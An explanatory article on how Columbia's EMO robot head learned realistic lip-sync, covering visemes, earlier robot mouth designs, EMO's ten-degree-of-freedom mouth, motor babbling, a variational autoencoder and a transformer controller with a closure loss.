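# How Columbia's EMO robot learned to lip-sync, and how well it does it

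## What is EMO, and why is lip movement hard for a robot?

EMO is a robotic head with a soft silicone face, built by Columbia University's Creative Machines Lab in New York. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* that the head had learned to move its lips in time with speech without anyone designing a movement for each sound. The paper was published in *Science Robotics* on 14 January 2026. Its fifteen authors include Yuhang Hu, who led the work for a PhD, and Hod Lipson, who directs the lab.

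Five videos accompany the paper. In one, the face practices by making random lip movements. In the others, EMO mouths single words such as "mama" and "blue", sentences shown alongside the results of cruder methods, phrases in eleven languages, and an English song from an AI music generator. *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), Columbia Engineering's announcement, describes the song as part of the robot's "debut album" and calls EMO the first robot able to learn lip motion for speech and singing. It attributes the skill to a mirror and hours of YouTube videos, while the paper describes a more specific procedure.

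EMO's voice comes from a loudspeaker and its lips play no part in making the sound, so the whole problem is making the mouth look as if it were speaking.

### What listeners get from lips

People watch a speaker's mouth more as a room gets louder. Hu and colleagues cite a figure of about 50 to 55% of gaze time in noisy settings. That figure comes from an eye-tracking experiment in which ten people watched long filmed monologues, some with recorded party noise. With little or no noise, they looked at the mouth only about 35% of the time, and otherwise at the eyes. Columbia Engineering's statement that lip motion takes almost half of our attention in face-to-face conversation therefore fits noisy settings better than quiet ones.

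Seeing a speaker's lips helps people understand speech. Li, Huang and Li (2026), in *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling*, cite earlier findings that in heavy noise it helps a listener about as much as a 15-decibel improvement in the speech-to-noise ratio. They put the gain in comprehension at 20 to 60% for older people and people with hearing loss.

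Lips can also mislead listeners. If a recording of "ba" accompanies film of a mouth forming "ga", many people hear "da". Psychologists call this the McGurk effect. A robot whose lips form the wrong shapes could therefore interfere with what the listener hears, as well as look clumsy.

### Sounds, shapes and the uncanny valley

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language. Changing the /p/ in "pat" to a /b/ makes the word "bat". A viseme is a visible mouth shape, and several phonemes often share one. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" look the same when mouthed because their first sounds are all bilabials, consonants that a speaker makes by closing both lips.

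Researchers broadly agree on phonemes but have no standard list of visemes. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that published lists mostly match on consonants and differ more on vowels. The bilabials are the most stable group: *Phoneme-to-viseme mappings* (2018) sets many such lists next to one another, including one from Disney, and most of them put /p/, /b/ and /m/ together. Some of the consonant groups in the list that the 2025 paper adopts look like this:

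| What a viewer sees | Sounds that share the shape | Words that begin alike to the eye |
|---|---|---|
| Both lips closed | /p/, /b/, /m/ | pat, bat, mat |
| Lower lip against the upper teeth | /f/, /v/ | fan, van |
| Lips pushed forward | /r/, /w/ | rest, west |
| Lips slightly apart, with the tongue doing most of the work | /t/, /d/, /s/, /z/ | tip, dip, sip, zip |

To form these shapes, a machine needs enough degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways a mechanism can move. The jaw of a wooden nutcracker has only one, so it can drop for "ah" but can't round the lips for "oo". EMO's lip mechanism has ten degrees of freedom.

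Viewers may judge a near-human face more harshly than a plainly artificial one. In *The Uncanny Valley*, the English translation of a 1970 essay, Mori (2012) proposed that people warm to a robot as it grows more humanlike, but feel uneasy when it comes very close to human. This dip in warmth is the uncanny valley. Mori's example is a prosthetic hand that seems real until somebody shakes it and feels that it is cold and boneless. Movement makes the dip deeper. One robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its designer said its smile turned creepy at half speed.

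Mori argued from examples like these and did not take measurements. He also recommended that designers stop short of the uncanny valley and build things that are clearly not human. Hu and colleagues at Columbia instead try to fix the lips of a humanoid face, starting from the premise that a robot with badly timed lips will look lifeless and lose people's trust.

### How talking robots moved their mouths before

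Many face robots open the jaw in proportion to the loudness of the voice. This method is simple, requires no knowledge of the words, and keeps the mouth roughly in time with the sound. But it produces the same mouth shape for "ee" and "oo" at the same volume, and it opens the jaw for a hummed /m/, when the lips should be closed.

Ishi, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of formant-based lip motion generation in tele-operated humanoid robots*, used more of the information in the sound. Their robots spoke with the voice of a distant operator. Software estimated the formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that make one vowel sound different from another, and converted them into a height and a width for the lips. Only one number had to be calibrated for each new speaker. Viewers rated the result as more natural than lip motion taken from video or motion capture, so motion calculated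 by a formula need not look worse than imitation. Formants mainly describe vowels, though, and are little help with a /p/, which is a short silence and then a burst.

Strathearn and Ma made a more detailed attempt in *A Novel Speech to Mouth Articulation System for Realistic Humanoid Robots* (2021). They gave their robot Euclid a mouth with separate mechanisms for the jaw, lips, mouth corners and tongue. A small controller reads the incoming audio signal as a number, and the jaw opens wider as the number rises. For the lips, they played words through the system and noted the range of readings for each sound: 3250 to 3300 for L, 3350 to 3440 for O, and 3420 to 3530 for U. When a reading falls within a range, the program sends the lip motors to preset positions.

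One typical difficulty is that the ranges for O and U overlap. "Hello" needed its own entry, as did "after", which the system kept misreading. The volume had to stay at a set level. Strathearn and Ma call the method machine learning, but people found the ranges and wrote them into the program. Strathearn and Ma also report that the risk of instability grew as they added words.

Euclid's measured lip-sync accuracy was 86.7%, meaning that it hit 52 of the 60 lip positions in a human reference. By the same measure, ten other humanoids scored between 10.5% and 70.7%, with Sophia the highest. These numbers deserve some caution because Euclid's score is based on one clip of 17 words, and the other robots' scores on online clips of 10 to 25 words, with each robot saying something different.

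The most systematic hand-made method, which is still in use, stores one movement per viseme and plays the movements in sequence. Li and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology sorted more than 60 components of Chinese syllables into 14 classes, recorded a typical lip movement for each class with a phone's depth camera, and wrote formulas that blend one movement into the next.

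Blending the lip shapes adds more work because speakers prepare for a sound while still making the one before it, which phoneticians call coarticulation. In the Chinese syllable "tu", the lips are already round for the vowel when the /t/ begins, so a stored shape for /t/ that suits some other vowel is wrong before /u/. Even fourteen classes allow 182 ordered pairs of different neighbours, and a designer who wants natural speech has to find a rule that suits them all or correct the bad ones individually. Li and colleagues add that rules for English transfer poorly to Chinese, so the designer has to repeat much of the work for a new language.

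Hu and colleagues also object that the program has to convert speech to text and then stretch or shorten each movement to match the speaker's pace, and that its rules do not improve with more data. They grant that such methods are simple and transparent, an advantage that Li and colleagues emphasize more. An engineer can find the setting that causes a bad /f/ and change it, whereas a large neural network has no such setting to adjust and may need computing power that a robot does not carry.

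### Why software for animated faces is not enough

Computer animation mostly no longer uses hand-made mouth shapes. Neural networks trained on large collections of talking-face video can now redraw the mouth in a film, or move a digital character's mouth, to match a soundtrack. The Columbia team uses one of these networks, Wav2Lip, to draw the movement that EMO's physical face should copy.

Software can put an on-screen lip anywhere in the next frame, but motors move a robot's lip, and they need time to start and stop. Silicone skin stretches unevenly and resists being pulled, parts of the mechanism can collide, and the face moves slightly after the command. The mechanism also cannot form some shapes that are easy to draw. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Smile Like You Mean It* that software driving a digital character may rely on a complete three-dimensional description of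 the face. The builder of a silicone face has no such description of how the skin will deform.

In an early experiment, Ishi, Liu and colleagues (2012) applied the same formant-based lip-sync method to an animated face and to the android Geminoid-F (*Evaluation of a formant-based speech-driven lip motion generation*). Viewers rated the animated face the most natural.

Li and colleagues met the same obstacle in 2026. They calculated how 27 measurements of a human face should translate into motor positions, then had to correct the results by hand because the silicone and linkages did not behave as calculated. Speed was also a problem, because the opening consonant of a Chinese syllable generally takes up less than a fifth of the syllable. When the mouth shapes were blended steadily at that natural timing, the motors could not finish closing the lips.

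### From Eva to EMO to AheadForm

The Columbia lab lets a robot learn by trial how its motors move its skin. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, *对话首形科技U航* (2026), Hu said the face project began in 2019.

Chen and colleagues presented an earlier robot face, Eva 2.0, in 2021. Ten motors pulled on its skin through nylon cords. Eva made 16,000 random movements while a camera recorded the results, and two neural networks were trained on the recordings. The first generated an image of Eva with a given human expression, and the second predicted the motor positions that would produce that image. Together they let Eva copy the expressions of people who had not been part of the training, with a response time of 0.18 seconds. The lip study uses the same two steps, first generating an image of the robot's own face with its lips in the right position and then finding the motor commands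 to match it.

EMO followed in March 2024, with 26 actuators and a camera in the pupil of each eye. In *Robot, can you say 'Cheese'?*, the university's account of that work, Evarts (2024) explains that a late smile looks insincere. The team therefore trained one network to spot the small changes in a face that come before a smile. EMO could predict a smile about 840 milliseconds ahead and smile at the same moment as the person. The researchers were already working to add conversation through a language model. Speaking is harder for a robot face than smiling, which is a single movement, because the mouth must change shape several times a second and any mismatch with the sound is noticeable.

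Hu also founded AheadForm, which makes robot heads. *China firm unveils humanoid robot head that blinks and mimics human expressions* (Ngo, 2025) says the company is based in Hangzhou and lists synchronized speech among its aims. In July 2026, *一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮* (周, 2026) reported the company's seventh round of funding since its founding in 2024, traced its technology to EMO, and said its main products were still heads and upper bodies.

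The *Science Robotics* paper lists AheadForm as Hu's present address and declares no competing interests. Hu had already founded the company, which makes faces of this kind, when the team submitted the paper in March 2025. Hu also led the hardware, software and formal analysis, and was the person most responsible for the results. The data, code and trained model are public, so other laboratories can check the measurements.

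## What can the robot's lips physically do?

EMO's mouth can open and close, widen and narrow, push its lips forward and turn them outward. Behind the silicone skin, servo motors, which turn to a commanded angle and hold it, move linkages made of rigid parts. Magnets join the linkages to the skin. Hu and colleagues count ten degrees of freedom in the mouth:

| Part of the mouth | Degrees of freedom | Main movements |
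|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 4 (two at each corner) | Back and outward-forward |
| Upper lip | 3 | Up and down, turning outward on the way down |
| Lower lip | 2 | Up and down, pivoting outward on the way up |
| Jaw | 1 | Up and down |

Columbia Engineering says EMO has 26 facial motors, including many that don't move the mouth. Hu and colleagues don't give a total. According to Quartz, three of the 26 motors in the 2024 version of the head moved the neck. If the 2026 head keeps that layout and has one motor for each of the mouth's ten degrees of freedom, then ten motors move the mouth, three move the neck, and thirteen are left for the eyes, eyelids, brows and everything else.

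Ten is a large number for a mouth alone. Eva 2.0 had ten for the skin of its whole face, plus two for the jaw.

### How each part moves the skin

Two stacked motors sit behind each corner of the mouth. They can move the corner around a small area, whereas a single motor could only move it back and forth along one path. Drawing the corners back widens the mouth, as in "ee", and pushing them forward puckers it, as in "oo". Hu and colleagues say this arrangement also helps the mouth seal tightly.

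Separate motors for the corners also let the mouth close in more than one way. Ohio State University's shorthand list of mouth shapes for animators describes B, M and P as a closed mouth whose width is "not important". The lips can therefore close for the B in "bee" or "boo" while the corners are already in position for the vowel, an overlap called coarticulation.

The upper lip turns outward as it comes down, much as a person's does in a pout. Hu and colleagues designed this movement for sounds such as /w/, /r/ and /u/. They do not explain how they divide the upper lip's three degrees of freedom, so it is unclear whether the outward turn has its own motor or follows from the downward movement.

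The lower lip also pivots outward, but it does so as it rises. The pivot is underactuated: no motor controls it directly, and it gives way as the lip moves. This keeps the hard mechanism from working against the soft lip, but the robot cannot set the pivot's angle separately from the lip's height.

The upper lip, lower lip and jaw have to work together to close the mouth. If one stops short, a gap can remain even when the other two have reached their positions.

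### Why pushing matters

Older face robots often move their skin with cables. Hu and colleagues cite their own lab's two Eva robots as examples. The original Eva had 12 facial "muscles" that could move the skin by at most 15 millimetres (Faraj, Selamet and colleagues, 2020, *Facially expressive humanoid robotic face*). In Eva 2.0, a nylon cord ran from a piece of fabric on the inside of the skin, through a tube, to a motor at the back of the skull.

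When the motor winds in such a cord, it pulls the skin toward the skull. When the motor lets the cord out, the silicone springs back to its molded shape, but only as fast as its own elasticity allows. The cord cannot push the skin forward past that shape, so a lip that rests flat cannot pucker. A rigid linkage can push the lip past its resting position, and its motor drives the movement in both directions.

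This argument holds for a few cords running straight back into the skull, but not for all cables. Human facial muscles only pull too, yet people can pucker because one of those muscles circles the mouth and squeezes the lips forward when it tightens. *A Face Robot which Imitates Human Musculoskeletal Skin System and Its Evaluation* (2026) describes a face with 65 wire-driven muscles that follow anatomically realistic paths. Some cables can also push. The prototype in *Facing the FACS* has six motors that move its skin through "push and pull cable arrangements".

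Cables also save space, because the motors can sit away from the skin they move. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Morpheus* that rigid mechanisms follow well-defined paths but are hard to fit into a head, while cables fit easily but are harder to control. They used rigid parts for the mouth and cables for the nose and cheeks. Adding the cables reduced the cheeks' average error from the target expression from 2.10 to 0.95 millimetres.

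In *ROSE*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a robot face that uses cables to move the lips and rigid parts to move the jaw, the mouth corners and the philtrum (the groove above the upper lip). EMO also uses rigid parts at the mouth corners.

The mechanical case for using linkages to push the lips is good, but Hu and colleagues did not measure how much this improves how realistic EMO's speech looks. They did not build a cable-driven copy of the mouth, and their experiments compare different ways of controlling the same hardware.

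### Magnets between the skin and the machine

Super glue holds small magnetic connectors to the inside of EMO's skin. These attach to four mechanical holders for the upper lip, the lower lip and the corners of the mouth. The connectors align the skin with the mechanism, let the mechanism both push and pull the skin, and can be detached by hand. The motors and linkages provide the mouth's ten degrees of freedom, although Nautilus' *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* (2026) credits the connectors with them.

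The magnets were most useful while the team was designing the face. Moving an attachment point slightly can change the whole shape of a pout in ways that are hard to calculate beforehand, so Hu and colleagues had to keep trying shapes and correcting positions. With magnets, they could take the skin off, change something and put it back.

Cords make each of these rounds slower because the builder has to find every cord's zero point again, the position from which the motor starts to pull. A cord that is too loose wastes the first part of the motor's turn, and one that is too tight distorts the face at rest.

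Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view after attaching the skin of their robot, Morpheus, with adhesive. They found that this made adjustments difficult and suggested magnets or clasps for future versions. In 2024, according to Quartz, 30 magnets already held EMO's skin in place and allowed the lab to change the robot's appearance.

Swapping the skin may still make EMO's lip movements less accurate, because a replacement with a slightly different thickness will stretch differently under the same motor commands. Hu and colleagues do not report whether EMO can speak equally well with a new skin straight away or has to practice again first.

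### Twelve shapes for forty sounds

Hu and colleagues designed the mouth to produce the shapes for 24 consonants and 16 vowels, which they sorted into 12 categories of mouth shape, an average of more than three sounds per category. English has about 37 to 41 phonemes, depending on the dialect and on how linguists count, so the list covers roughly all the sounds of the language.

For typical human lip shapes, they refer to the Preston Blair phoneme series, a set of mouth drawings that animators use. These are some of the shapes they describe, with words from their tests:

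| What the viewer should see | Sounds | Test word | What the mouth has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lips sealed | /p/, /b/, /m/ | mama | Bring both lips and the jaw together |
| Lower lip against the upper teeth | /f/, /v/ | father | Raise the lower lip without closing the mouth |
| Lips in a pout | /w/, /r/ | between | Turn the upper lip outward and bring the corners forward |
| Rounded opening | /u/, /o/ | blue | Keep the corners forward with the lips apart |
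| Upper teeth showing | /h/, /l/, /n/ | hat | Keep the upper lip clear of the teeth |
| Upper and lower teeth showing | "ch", "j" | chop | Part the lips with the jaw nearly closed |

Several of these shapes need the lips and jaw to do different things at once. For /f/, the lower lip has to rise while the upper lip stays out of the way. If the jaw alone closes the mouth, the lips meet and the viewer sees a /p/ or /b/.

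The 12 categories describe what the hardware should be able to form. A neural network chooses EMO's motor positions from moment to moment, rather than playing 12 stored movements in order as the older viseme systems do.

Hu and colleagues provide pictures of the robot making the mouth shapes they claim it covers. The pictures are reasonable evidence that the mouth can form these shapes, but they don't show whether the lips can reach them in time during a sentence. Lipson has acknowledged particular trouble with B and W, although the mouth was built to make the shapes for both sounds.

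The grouping is also partly a matter of judgment. Hu and colleagues put /h/ with /l/ and /n/, while the Ohio State list puts it with D, SH and TH. That list defines many shapes relative to the one before. R is narrower, T and S are wider, and a hard G or K leaves the shape unchanged.

### What the mouth leaves out

A few lip shapes can cover many sounds because the tongue forms many of them out of sight. A Colorado Department of Education chart lists 17 English stops, fricatives and affricates, the consonants made by blocking or narrowing the flow of air. Only /p/, /b/, /f/ and /v/ use the lips. Twelve use the tongue, and /h/ comes from the larynx.

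Hu and colleagues describe no moving tongue in EMO. This hardly matters for /k/ and /g/, because the tongue touches the soft palate at the back of the mouth, where viewers rarely see it. It matters more for the "th" in "think", which speakers make with the tongue between the teeth, and for /l/, where the tip of the tongue is often visible. EMO can part its lips and show its teeth for these sounds, but it lacks the moving tongue that distinguishes them. Morpheus, by contrast, has two motors for its tongue.

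Hu and colleagues present "cat" and "hat" as tests of the final /t/, and say that a plosive, a consonant that stops the air and then releases it, requires the lips to close briefly. That is true of /p/ and /b/, but a speaker stops the air for /t/ with the tongue behind the upper teeth. The lips can stay open, so a robot that closed them at the end of "cat" would look as if it were saying "cap".

EMO's jaw is also simpler than a person's, since it only moves up and down. Morpheus's jaw can slide sideways too, though this probably adds more to facial expressions than to ordinary speech. Hu and colleagues say that more degrees of freedom "in the appropriate ways" would improve their robot, but they don't say which ones they would add. For speech, a tongue seems the most obvious addition.

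### Why some shapes stay out of reach

Even a shape that the mechanism can hold may be impossible to reach in the middle of a word, because of the inertia of the motor and the parts attached to it. Suppose that a motor starts at rest, accelerates as hard as it can for half of the available time *t*, and brakes equally hard for the other half. With a maximum acceleration *a*, it covers a distance of

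*d* = *a t*² / 4.

If acceleration were the only limit, halving the time a lip has to move would cut the distance it can travel to a quarter. A lip that can travel 8 millimetres in a slow syllable would manage only 2 millimetres in one spoken twice as fast. These distances are illustrative, not measurements of EMO. "Papa" is demanding because the lips must close, open, close and open again, and if the next command arrives too early, they turn back before they meet.

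The skin causes a different problem because it is one continuous elastic sheet. Pulling a corner of the mouth back also stretches the upper and lower lips, which makes them harder to push forward. Some combinations, such as corners far back with a strong pout, make the motors work against each other. The skin then settles where the forces balance, which may be some way from the commanded shape, and allowing more time does not correct the error.

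The skin also responds unevenly. Chen and colleagues found that a motor in Eva 2.0 had to turn past a certain angle before the face moved clearly and steadily, so they allowed each motor only five positions. Zhang and colleagues found that the skin's material and thickness affected the quality of Morpheus's expressions.

Collisions between linkages set a harder limit. Zhang and colleagues restricted the range of each of Morpheus's motors before letting it move at random, so that its parts would not collide. When a drawing of EMO's face shows a mouth shape that the robot cannot make, EMO has to find the closest one it can make.

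## How did the robot learn to control its own lips?

EMO learned to control its lips from thousands of pictures of its own face, each stored with the motor command that produced it. A neural network compresses each picture into 16 numbers, and a search uses those numbers to find the commands most useful for speech. Another network then turns a sequence of target mouth shapes into a smooth sequence of commands. Nobody labeled the pictures or programmed a movement for each sound, so Hu and colleagues call the method self-supervised.

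### From a wanted face to a motor command

For speech, EMO's software starts with a picture of the mouth shape the robot should make and has to find a motor command that produces it. Engineers call this an inverse problem. The opposite problem, finding out what a command does to the face, is easy because you can send the command to the motors and look.

Engineers can often calculate the motor commands that put a rigid robot arm in a given position from the lengths of its parts and the angles of its joints, but they have no such formula for a silicone skin. Different commands may also produce nearly the same lip shape. For example, lowering the jaw a little while raising the lower lip could look much the same as leaving both alone.

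Trying every command would take too long. If each of the mouth's ten degrees of freedom had only five positions, there would be 9,765,625 (5¹⁰) combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take 113 days.

Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with Eva 2.0. Matching human expressions with motor commands by hand would have taken extensive trial and error. The robot avoided this by moving randomly in front of a camera. Because each command comes before its picture, the software already has the correct command for every picture.

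### Random movements in front of a camera

EMO opened, closed, pushed out and drew back its lips in many combinations while a color camera filmed them. This procedure is called motor babbling, after the babbling of infants, and roboticists have used it since the early 1990s. Hu and colleagues trained their networks on 20,000 frames from the video, each paired with its motor command.

The 20,000 frames are a small collection, equivalent to about 11 minutes of film at 30 frames a second, although Hu and colleagues don't say how long the recording took. In the public data release, the images and commands fit into a 94-megabyte file. Even if each degree of freedom had only five positions, 20,000 frames could cover only 0.2% of the possible combinations, so the networks have to interpolate between the recorded examples.

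In Columbia Engineering's account of this stage, the robot instead made faces in front of a mirror, like a child. Hu and colleagues don't mention a mirror in their method. They describe a front-facing camera in the main text and, in a figure caption, a side-view camera that captured the lips' three-dimensional shape. It is unclear whether they used both. A side view would help with a pout, which is hard to judge from the front.

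The mirror may have started as an analogy for learning in front of a camera. In the university's 2024 account of EMO's smile, Evarts wrote that the team put the robot in front of a camera, and that it learned much as people do when they practice expressions in a mirror. But in *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*, Lipson told The Debrief that the robot's AI learns by watching humans, "then watching itself in the mirror, and comparing".

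Whether the robot used a mirror makes little difference to its learning, because each picture is paired with a command either way. A mirror would swap left and right, but it would do so in every picture.

Lipson's word "comparing" could be more misleading, because all the comparing happens before EMO speaks, when the team prepares the data and trains the networks. While EMO speaks, the network that controls its lips receives no camera images, so it can't compare the face with the intended shape and correct it. If the skin slipped on its magnets, the network would keep sending the same commands.

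The 2024 study used the same kind of data. *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* (Hu et al., 2024) reports that the robot made only symmetrical expressions during this stage, partly to keep the model small. The lip study's paper does not state whether it kept that restriction, but it would suit speech, in which the two sides of the mouth mostly move together.

Motor babbling also works on robot heads with other designs. Fu and colleagues collected 129,431 pairs of images and motor positions from their own robot head, more than six times as many as the Columbia team collected, and retrained EMO's lip-control network on them.

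### Sixteen numbers for each picture

A picture contains far more numbers than are needed to describe a mouth. Chen and colleagues cropped their pictures of Eva to 480 by 320 pixels, each with three color values, for a total of 460,800 numbers. Comparing two such pictures pixel by pixel reveals little about the lips, because a slight change in the lighting alters thousands of pixels without changing the mouth.

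Hu and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network with two halves: an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that approximately rebuilds the image from them. The list, called a latent vector, has 16 numbers for each picture of EMO. The network learns whatever 16 quantities help it rebuild the pictures, so they don't have names such as "jaw height" or "lip width".

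The 2024 system worked from 113 landmarks, points that software places on facial features. Landmarks can trace the outline of the lips, but the outline may be nearly the same whether or not the teeth are showing. A latent vector comes from the whole picture, so it can also capture whether the teeth are showing, which helps to distinguish /f/ from an open vowel.

The encoder doesn't give a single value for each of the 16 numbers. It gives a mean, μ, and a spread, σ, and the software draws a value at random from that range before passing it to the decoder. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a score that is lower when the network does better:

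VAE loss = *a* × reconstruction error + *b* × Kullback-Leibler penalty

The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one. If training minimized only this error, the encoder could give each picture its own isolated spot, and two nearly identical mouths might end up far apart.

The Kullback-Leibler penalty discourages this by measuring how far the encoder's ranges depart from a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. In its usual form, the penalty for each of the 16 numbers is

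½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is zero when the mean μ is 0 and the spread σ is 1. Moving the mean to 2 raises it to 2. Keeping the mean at 0 and narrowing the spread to 0.1 raises it to about 1.8. The encoder is therefore penalized both for putting a picture far from the center and for tying it to an exact point.

As a result, the ranges of different pictures overlap. The decoder receives slightly different numbers each time it rebuilds the same face, so it works best when nearby numbers stand for similar faces. The rest of the method depends on this because it treats a short distance between two latent vectors as a sign that the two mouths look alike.

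The weights *a* and *b* balance the two aims. If *b* is too large, the rebuilt faces blur and may lose small details, such as a narrow gap between the lips. Hu and colleagues say they scaled the two terms but don't give the values in the paper.

### Putting real and synthesized faces in one space

When EMO speaks, it has to match pictures from a target video, a computer-generated film of its own face speaking the words. The networks therefore have to handle synthesized pictures as well as real ones.

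Suppose an encoder trained only on photographs used two latent values instead of 16, and gave a photograph of EMO with closed lips the values 0.2 and −1.0. A synthesized picture of the same closed lips is a little blurrier, so the encoder might give it 1.4 and −0.3. If photographs of a pout have those values, the controller will send the command for a pout instead of closed lips.

Hu and colleagues dealt with this by training the VAE in two steps. They first trained it on the 20,000 real frames alone, which gave them a reference position for every photograph. They then continued training with the real frames and 5,173 synthesized ones, while trying to keep the latent vectors close to those from the first step. Synthesized frames made up about a fifth of the combined set.

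The reference matters because the commands are paired with the photographs. If further training could freely change how the network represents the photographs, its representations of the two kinds of picture might match but no longer correspond to what it had learned about the real face.

This procedure does not guarantee that every synthesized mouth has a latent vector close to that of the right photograph. Hu and colleagues don't report the most direct check, which would be to measure the distance between the latent vectors of real and synthesized pictures of the same known mouth shape. Any mismatch would also affect their main accuracy score, latent error, which relies on these vectors.

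### Searching for the commands that speech needs

Random movements produce many faces that nobody makes while talking, and may produce few examples of the shapes common in speech. Hu and colleagues therefore used the synthesized videos to choose which commands to keep.

For each synthesized frame, the software calculates the distance from its latent vector, *L*′, to the latent vector of every real frame, *L*. It uses the Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to 16 dimensions:

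*d* = √[(*L*′₁ − *L*₁)² + (*L*′₂ − *L*₂)² + … + (*L*′₁₆ − *L*₁₆)²]

The software then finds the real frame nearest to the synthesized one and saves the command that produced that real frame. If each frame were described by two numbers instead of 16, a synthesized frame might lie at (0.5, 1.0). A real frame at (0.4, 1.2) would be 0.22 away and another at (1.1, 1.0) would be 0.60 away, so the software would save the first frame's command.

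The nearest frame may still be a poor match, especially at first. Hu and colleagues add Gaussian noise, random changes that are usually small but occasionally large, and repeat the matching. They don't describe exactly what happens between rounds. The most natural reading is that EMO performs the slightly altered commands, the camera records the new faces, and these join the candidates for the next search.

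A made-up example with one motor shows why this would help. Suppose the right angle for a mouth shape is 42 degrees and the closest one in the random data is 30. Small random changes to 30 might give 25, 33 and 37, and the picture taken at 37 would match best. Changes to 37 might then give 34, 41 and 46, and the search would keep 41. The software doesn't need to be given the right angle, because it selects each angle by how well the picture matches.

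Hu and colleagues stopped after four rounds, when they considered the results satisfactory. They don't show how much each round improved the match, so it is hard to know whether two rounds would have been enough or eight would have been better.

The search also makes it less clear what the 20,000 frames are. Hu and colleagues say that the robot began with random movements, but elsewhere they describe the 20,000 samples as following typical speech patterns. So the training set seems to include the results of the search, or to consist entirely of them. If so, the movements were less random by the end of the collection than at the start.

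### From single frames to smooth movement

The search could in principle control the robot on its own, by finding the nearest real frame for each frame of the target video and sending the command that produced it. But it treats every frame separately. If two different commands produce almost the same picture, it may select one for one frame and the other for the next, which makes the motors jump and the lips shake.

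To prevent this, Hu and colleagues use another network, the facial action transformer (FAT). A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence and learns how much each item should influence the others. Hu and colleagues call the FAT the "Robot Inverse Transformer" in one figure caption, and Fu and colleagues use the initials of that name, RIT.

At each step, according to the paper's diagram, the FAT works with the following information:

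| Part of the network | What goes in | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The last two motor commands | Where the lips have just been |
| Decoder | The latent vectors of the current and next target frames | Where the lips should be now and a moment later |

The network then produces two motor commands, one for the current frame and one for the next. If each command has one number for each of the mouth's ten degrees of freedom, the network takes in 52 numbers and outputs 20.

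The past commands help the robot choose between commands that would make its lips look the same. If the jaw has been nearly closed for two frames, a command that keeps it there and moves only the lower lip makes more sense than one that suddenly drops the jaw. The two past commands also show which way the lips are moving. In "mama", the lips pass through the same half-open position while opening and while closing, and the robot can't tell which is happening from a single picture.

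At 30 frames a second, the next target frame lets the network prepare for a movement about a thirtieth of a second ahead. That is long enough to soften a change of direction but much shorter than most speech sounds. Any longer preparation, such as rounding the lips well before an "oo", must already be in the target video.

Hu and colleagues gave the FAT latent vectors from the real footage, along with the preceding commands, and trained it to predict the commands that EMO had actually received. The training used no sound, so the FAT learned how to make a given series of mouth shapes, but it relies on the target video to show which shapes go with the words.

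In training, the two past commands come from the recordings and are always right. When EMO speaks, they are the network's own earlier outputs, so a mistake in one step can affect the next. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a network partly on its own predictions to prepare it for such errors in *Eye, Robot*, later work from the same lab on the robot's gaze. The lip study doesn't describe this step, but the risk is probably smaller for the lips because each target frame gives the network a new image to aim for.

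### Doubling the data by running it backward

Hu and colleagues doubled the FAT's training set to 40,000 frames by adding a copy of the recordings playing backward. A mouth that opens in the original closes in the copy, so the network trains on both movements through the same shapes.

Reversing the recordings is an easy way to add variety, but it adds no new mouth shapes. It also treats the face as if it moved the same way in both directions, which is only approximately true. The soft skin lags slightly behind the motors, so in a reversed recording it appears to move before they do, which can't happen on the real robot. The approximation should be good for slow movements and worse for quick ones, such as the release of a /p/.

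### An extra penalty for open lips

The FAT's loss also has two parts. The first is the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the predicted command, *Â*, and the recorded one, *A*, over a sequence of *N* frames:

mean absolute error = (1/*N*) × the sum of |*A* − *Â*|

This treats errors in either direction alike, but one direction looks worse to viewers. When EMO closes its lips for a /b/, the soft silicone absorbs most of the difference if they press slightly too hard, but stopping slightly too soon leaves a gap that makes the /b/ look wrong.

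Hu and colleagues therefore added a closure loss, which covers one actuator each for the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw. If *u*, *l* and *j* are the recorded positions of these actuators, and a hat marks the predicted ones, the loss for a single frame is

closure loss = *k*₀ max(0, *û* − *u*) + *k*₁ max(0, *l* − *l̂*) + *k*₂ max(0, *j* − *ĵ*).

The expression max(0, *x*) equals *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise, so each term counts errors in only one direction. The constants *k*₀, *k*₁ and *k*₂ set the weight of each actuator. For a longer sequence, the software adds the results for all frames.

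The upper-lip term is reversed relative to the other two because the upper lip closes by moving down, while the lower lip and jaw close by moving up. Hu and colleagues don't say which way each scale runs, but the loss only makes sense if higher numbers correspond to opening the upper lip and lower numbers to opening the lower lip and jaw.

The following numbers are illustrative. All three constants are 1, and every prediction misses its target by 0.05.

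| Actuator | Target | Prediction too open | Closure loss | Prediction too closed | Closure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lip | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lower lip | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Jaw | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.15 | | 0 |

The ordinary errors of the three actuators add up to 0.15 in both cases. The total loss is the mean absolute error plus λ times the closure loss, where λ is another weight. If λ is also 1 and we sum the ordinary errors instead of averaging them, the total loss is 0.30 for the mouth that is too open and 0.15 for the one that is too closed.

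The closure loss matters most when the same inputs can lead to different lip positions. Suppose they lead equally often to an upper-lip position of 0.4 and one of 0.6. With the mean absolute error alone, every prediction from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally good, because moving closer to one answer means moving away from the other by the same amount. Adding the closure loss makes 0.4 the best prediction, because it is the more closed position.

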